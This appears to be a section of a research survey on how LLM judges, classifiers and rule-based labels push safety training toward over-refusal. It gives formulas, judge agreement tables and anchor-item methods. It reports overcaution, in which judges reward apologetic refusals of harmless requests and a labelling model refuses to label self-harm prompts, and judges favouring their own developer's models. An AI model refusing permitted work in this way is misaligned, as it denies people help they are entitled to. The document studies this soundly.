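In this recipe, the label on the prompt determines which response wins, so no rater compares the two. For the painkiller question, the answer wins if the label is "safe" and the refusal wins if it is "harmful".

Suppose that 60% of similar dosage questions are labelled harmful and that an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model can't distinguish them from the other 40%. The model then scores refusing ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 points, higher than answering. This is close to the 0.37-point gap produced by a pool in which 70% of raters were cautious. With β = 0.1 and equal starting odds of refusing and answering, the trained system would again answer only about 2% of these questions.

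The classifier also has its own risk threshold. If it is too cautious, it discards full answers to safe dosage questions and keeps vaguer ones. It also accepts mildly risky answers to harmful prompts as examples of unsafe behaviour. Both errors train the reward model to favour caution. A classifier that is too tolerant has the opposite effect.

A written policy can also set the threshold, as in the rule-based labels that Lyu and Rahmani tested in their October 2026 audit. If a language model records the painkiller question's topic as benign, the rules label the answer as preferred. If it records the topic as self-harm and the request as asking for step-by-step instructions, they label the refusal as preferred. Anyone can read the rules and object to them, but the label still depends on how the model classified the request.

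Lyu and Rahmani compared those readings with the votes of six people on 200 prompts. The model, Llama 3.3 70B, recorded a request for step-by-step instructions in every prompt where the people's most common vote was that there was one, but also in 43 prompts where their most common vote was that there was none. On sensitive topics, these false positives push labels toward refusal. The model also recorded an educational purpose 36 times when the people didn't, which can push labels the other way, so the net effect is unclear.

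The model's refusals can also remove data. It failed to label eight of the 200 prompts, writing a refusal or a supportive message instead. All eight were among the 22 harmful prompts about self-harm, so a project that dropped failed outputs would lose more than a third of that category. All the prompts that Lyu and Rahmani used for training received labels.

They also recomputed their 465 training labels with two other models reading the requests. The rules and answer pairs stayed the same.

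| Model reading the requests | Labels kept | Labels reversed | No label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | 409 | 46 | 10 |
| Mistral Large | 396 | 40 | 29 |

Changing the labelling model therefore reversed about one label in ten. Lyu and Rahmani did not train a system on these alternative labels, so the effect on refusals is unknown.

### How much LLM judges differ in caution

Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *aipsy-judge*, measured differences between LLM judges with a crossed design. Three models from three developers each went through 20 scripted conversations about mental health, companionship or coaching five times, producing 3,000 messages in total. Small or mid-sized models from the same developers then scored every message from 0 to 5 on several aspects of psychological safety, using identical instructions. A score below a fixed cut-off counted as a failure. A boundary failure, for example,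 is a reply that encourages the user to depend on the AI.

The table gives the share of applicable messages that each judge marked as failing. It also gives two measures of agreement, Krippendorff's alpha and the average intraclass correlation (ICC) between pairs of judges. Both equal 1 when agreement is perfect.

| | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Alpha | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
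| Boundary failures | 28.6% | 19.5% | 5.4% | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| Poor crisis handling | 26.7% | 30.8% | 9.7% | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Unsafe advice | 4.1% | 15.3% | 1.5% | 0.47 | 0.34 |

GPT's and Gemini's flag rates for boundary failures differ by nearly 2 logits. A single caution value for each judge would still be misleading, because GPT flagged more boundary failures than Claude but only about a quarter as many cases of unsafe advice. The judges agreed most on whether a message involved a crisis (alpha 0.80) and least on empathy (0.24).

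The alphas need careful interpretation. For consistency of tone, alpha was 0.81 but the ICC was only 0.28. Keeman and Keeman attribute the high alpha to judges giving nearly everything a top score, but that would normally lower alpha, because it corrects for chance agreement.

One psychologist, who had helped design the test, also scored 173 of the messages. On boundaries, GPT was on average 0.64 points stricter than the psychologist, Claude was 0.53 points stricter and Gemini was 0.49 points more lenient. The three judges' average score was within 0.10 points of the psychologist's. Keeman and Keeman still call averaging unsafe, because the average keeps part of a lenient judge's error in the most serious cases. Gemini gave full marks for crisis handling to a reply that did too little for a user who had the means of self-harm at hand, and the three-judge average for that reply was still above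 3. On crisis handling overall, Gemini was 1.89 points more lenient than the psychologist, based on only about 11 messages.

The paper also reports that Gemini favoured its own developer's model, scoring that model's messages 0.99 points higher than the other judges did. Much of this gap is general leniency, since the published averages imply that Gemini also scored other developers' messages about 0.56 points higher. The same averages imply that Claude scored other developers' messages about 0.9 points lower than the other judges did, but its own developer's messages only 0.12 points lower. Claude may therefore have favoured its own developer's model too, although judges have little room to differ on messages they all score near 5.

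Adjusting a judge's threshold can't always make it agree with other judges. Qwen3-14B, an open model, failed only 0.5% of messages, while the three main judges failed 14.9% on average. Its overall scores had almost no rank correlation with theirs (0.01), so lowering its threshold would make it fail more messages, but not the same ones they failed.

### Consistency, agreement with people and apologies

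*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 judges from five model families on 2,303 pairs of answers to safety-related prompts. Each judge chose the safer answer or declared a tie. Trained people had judged the same pairs.

The researchers also added an apology, such as "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this", to the start of an answer and left the rest unchanged. In one test, the judge compared the original answer with its apologetic copy, so the right verdict was a tie. The net preference in the table is the apologetic copy's share of wins minus the original's. In a more realistic test, the judge compared answers from two different models, and the researchers measured how much the apology raised a model's win rate.

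| Judge | Verdicts changed on a second run | Agreement with people | Net preference for the apologetic copy | Change in win rate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 5.7% | 67% | +97% | +15 |
| GPT-4o | 3.1% | 68% | +83% | +13 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.2% | 71% | +66% | +6 |
| Command R Plus | 0.7% | 62% | −2% | +1 |
| Command R | 1.6% | 62% | −49% | −8 |

Depending on the judge, between 0% and 5.7% of verdicts changed on a second run, even at the setting meant to make outputs repeatable. Most of these changes cancelled out across all 11 judges, and no model's win rate moved by more than a percentage point. Consistency is a poor measure of a judge's quality. Command R Plus was more consistent than Llama 3 70B but agreed with people less often.

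The language-model judges' agreement with people ranged from 62% to 71% overall and stayed below 60% for self-harm. Some of the disagreement probably comes from the instructions, since people had a detailed guide while the judges had a short question and two examples. People were also encouraged to pick the higher-quality answer when both were equally safe, but the judges were told to call a tie.

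The order of the answers could matter even more than an apology, and it shifted one judge's results by 29 points. These judges date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may be less affected.

### Why a liking for apologies can reward refusals

An apology at the start of an answer is usually a sign of refusal. A judge that gives extra credit for apologetic wording will therefore tend to favour refusals, whether or not the request is risky. The harm-weight formula can represent this with a bonus *b* for the refusal:

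$$P(\text{comply preferred}) = \sigma(\Delta\text{helpfulness} - \lambda\,\Delta\text{risk} - b)$$

Suppose answering adds 2 units of helpfulness, as in the painkiller example. It adds 1 unit of risk if the request is borderline and none if the request is harmless.

| Judge | Prefers answering a borderline request | Prefers answering a harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerant (λ = 1, *b* = 0) | 73% | 88% |
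| Cautious (λ = 3, *b* = 0) | 27% | 88% |
| Tolerant, likes apologies (λ = 1, *b* = 2) | 27% | 50% |

The last two judges look the same on borderline requests, but only the preference for apologies carries over to harmless ones. A project that tests its judge only on borderline requests could mistake one problem for the other. The test should also include harmless requests and refusals without an apology, because a cautious judge would still prefer such refusals on risky requests.

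Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant did not train a system on these judgments, so the effect on refusals is an inference. It would add to the problem Kim and Kim found, where stock refusal sentences in the training answers made models refuse harmless prompts more often.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also tried juries, which decide by majority vote. The best one combined Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, partly because the last two had opposite position biases. This jury was much less sensitive to irrelevant wording and order than a typical single judge, but apologies and position still affected it. Combining judges cancels biases that point in opposite directions, but most of the 11 judges were biased towards apologies. The researchers chose the jury's members using results from the same data, so it might do less well on new pairs. All three juries agreed with people 70–71% of the time,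 no more often than the best single judge.

### Judges that count refusals

Researchers often use another language model as a judge to count how many requests a trained system refuses, so the judge's errors also affect the count. In the refusal audit described earlier, from *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) put survey questions about social values to 26 models. They identified refusals with a phrase search and a small judge model, Gemma 3 4B.

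Three people read 500 of the supposed refusals and found that 136 (27%) contained a real answer. A rule-based screen flagged almost the same number in this sample, 138 (27.6%). But it flagged 36.5% of all the supposed refusals, and that difference is too large to be due to chance, so the sample probably didn't represent the whole set well. The true error rate may be anywhere from about 27% to 36%.

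In the disputed answers, a model might say it has no data and then give its best estimate, or decline to share an opinion and then offer a number as an illustration. Whether these count as refusals depends partly on how broadly the judge defines refusal.

The errors changed the results for some models far more than for others. The researchers measured how much more often a model refused sensitive questions than ordinary ones, then removed the apparent errors.

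| Model | Extra refusals of sensitive questions | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| FANAR-1.9B | 20.5 points | 1.9 points |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 27.3 points | 11.6 points |
| Average of 26 models | 7.3 points | 6.2 points |

A system trained on cautious raters' choices might hedge more without refusing more, and a judge that mistakes hedging for refusal would record this as a rise in refusals. The human check covered only answers the judge had labelled as refusals, so it doesn't show how many refusals the judge missed.

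### Do the remedies for people carry over?

Rasch analysis works for language models with little change. Jiao, Song and Lee (2025), in *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model*, applied it to ten models and human experts who scored two types of writing. They found that GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best combination of accuracy, consistency and small rater effects. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) instead fits separate statistical models to human and machine ratings of summaries. Each fit has its own zero point, so you can't tell from the severity values which group is stricter unless something links the two scales. A safety project that wants this comparison should have people and models rate the same items and analyse all the ratings together.

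The sign of severity estimates needs checking here too, because in *Rating the Raters* (2026), which applies the Rasch model to hate speech, a "severe" rater is one who flags less.

Repeating items is less informative when the judge gives nearly the same output every time. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, instead changed the wording of the judge's prompt and checked whether seven judges' measurements stayed stable. A safety project could reword its policy and run the same check. If many labels change when the policy's meaning hasn't, the judge is responding to something other than the rule.

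Anchor items may be more useful with language models than with people, because a developer can replace or update a model without warning. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an essay-scoring study with over 100,000 scores, compared five pairs of model versions. In all five, severity changed by more than chance would explain, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. One provider also restricted access to an older judge during the study, which the researchers discovered through their check items.

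*Who Drifted* (2026) proposes mixing anchor items, which have fixed human labels, into a judge's normal work. If a system's scores fall but the anchors' scores don't, the system has probably changed. If the anchors' scores also move, the judge has changed.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a study of nearly 15,000 judgments, found that a new version of a judge model can change scoring in ways other than shifting the average. It recommends testing every new version on anchors before using it, and responding differently to each kind of change.

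| Change on the anchors | What it means for safety ratings | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Scores shift but items keep their order | The judge's threshold has moved | Adjust the new scores |
| Items change places | The judge weighs harms differently | Rescore the old items with the new judge |
| Scores no longer separate the items | The judge discriminates too poorly | Don't use the new judge |

A language model can rate thousands of anchors cheaply, so the main cost is getting reliable human labels for them. Under the Rasch model, 400 borderline anchors would measure the language model's caution with a standard error of about 0.1 logits. The project should keep the anchors private, since later language models might be trained on published ones.

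Feedback is harder to transfer to an LLM judge, because a private report doesn't affect its next batch of ratings unless a developer changes the prompt or trains the model further. Keeman and Keeman further trained an open model on a blend of the three main judges' scores, which they had adjusted in light of the psychologist's ratings. The first version caught 40% of the failures in these adjusted scores, up from 22%, but left out the crisis warning in almost every output. The next version restored the warning but rated advice and boundaries too harshly. The final version caught 49% of the failures and agreed better with the adjusted scores overall, raising the ICC from 0.64 to 0.75. Most of the messages in that comparison were probably also training examples, so the improvement on new messages could be smaller. Correcting one kind of judgment can worsen another, which is a reason to repeat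 the whole test after each change.

### One consistent judge or many different people

Using one language model for every label prevents some of the problems that arise with human raters. Medical and cybersecurity requests no longer go to teams with different risk thresholds, and two nearly identical requests are more likely to get the same label. But any systematic error the model makes affects the whole dataset.

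If a language model judge is 1.4 logits more cautious than the project's standard (one standard deviation in Homan and colleagues' pool of people), it will flag about 80% of items that should be flagged half the time, however many items it labels. The average caution of 100 people drawn at random from that pool would have a standard error of 0.14 logits, because their individual differences would largely cancel out. Averaging loses this advantage if most of the people share the same bias, or if the project recruits from an unusually cautious group.

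A single judge's error can be easier to correct if someone measures it. If the judge is 1.4 logits too cautious on every topic, subtracting 1.4 from the log-odds of each flag corrects the error. This requires scores or probabilities rather than labels alone. It also assumes that the judge is equally cautious on every topic, but the results for the three judges in Keeman and Keeman's study suggest that caution will often vary by topic.

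Consistent ratings can also hide a judge's errors. Lyu and Rahmani cite a study of two judges in commercial use whose results were highly repeatable but strongly biased by the order of the answers. If a developer uses the same judge to label training data and to test the finished system, the system will tend to score well on behavior it learned from the judge's errors.

Adding more models helps only if they make different mistakes. In the largest disagreements about empathy, all three of Keeman and Keeman's judges gave scores of 4 or 5 to warm but empty replies that the psychologist scored 1 or 2. In Oesterling and colleagues' study, any two LLM judges disagreed on 10–20% of items. A project could have people rate the items on which its judges disagree, but it should also have them rate a random sample of the others, because judges that make the same mistake will agree.
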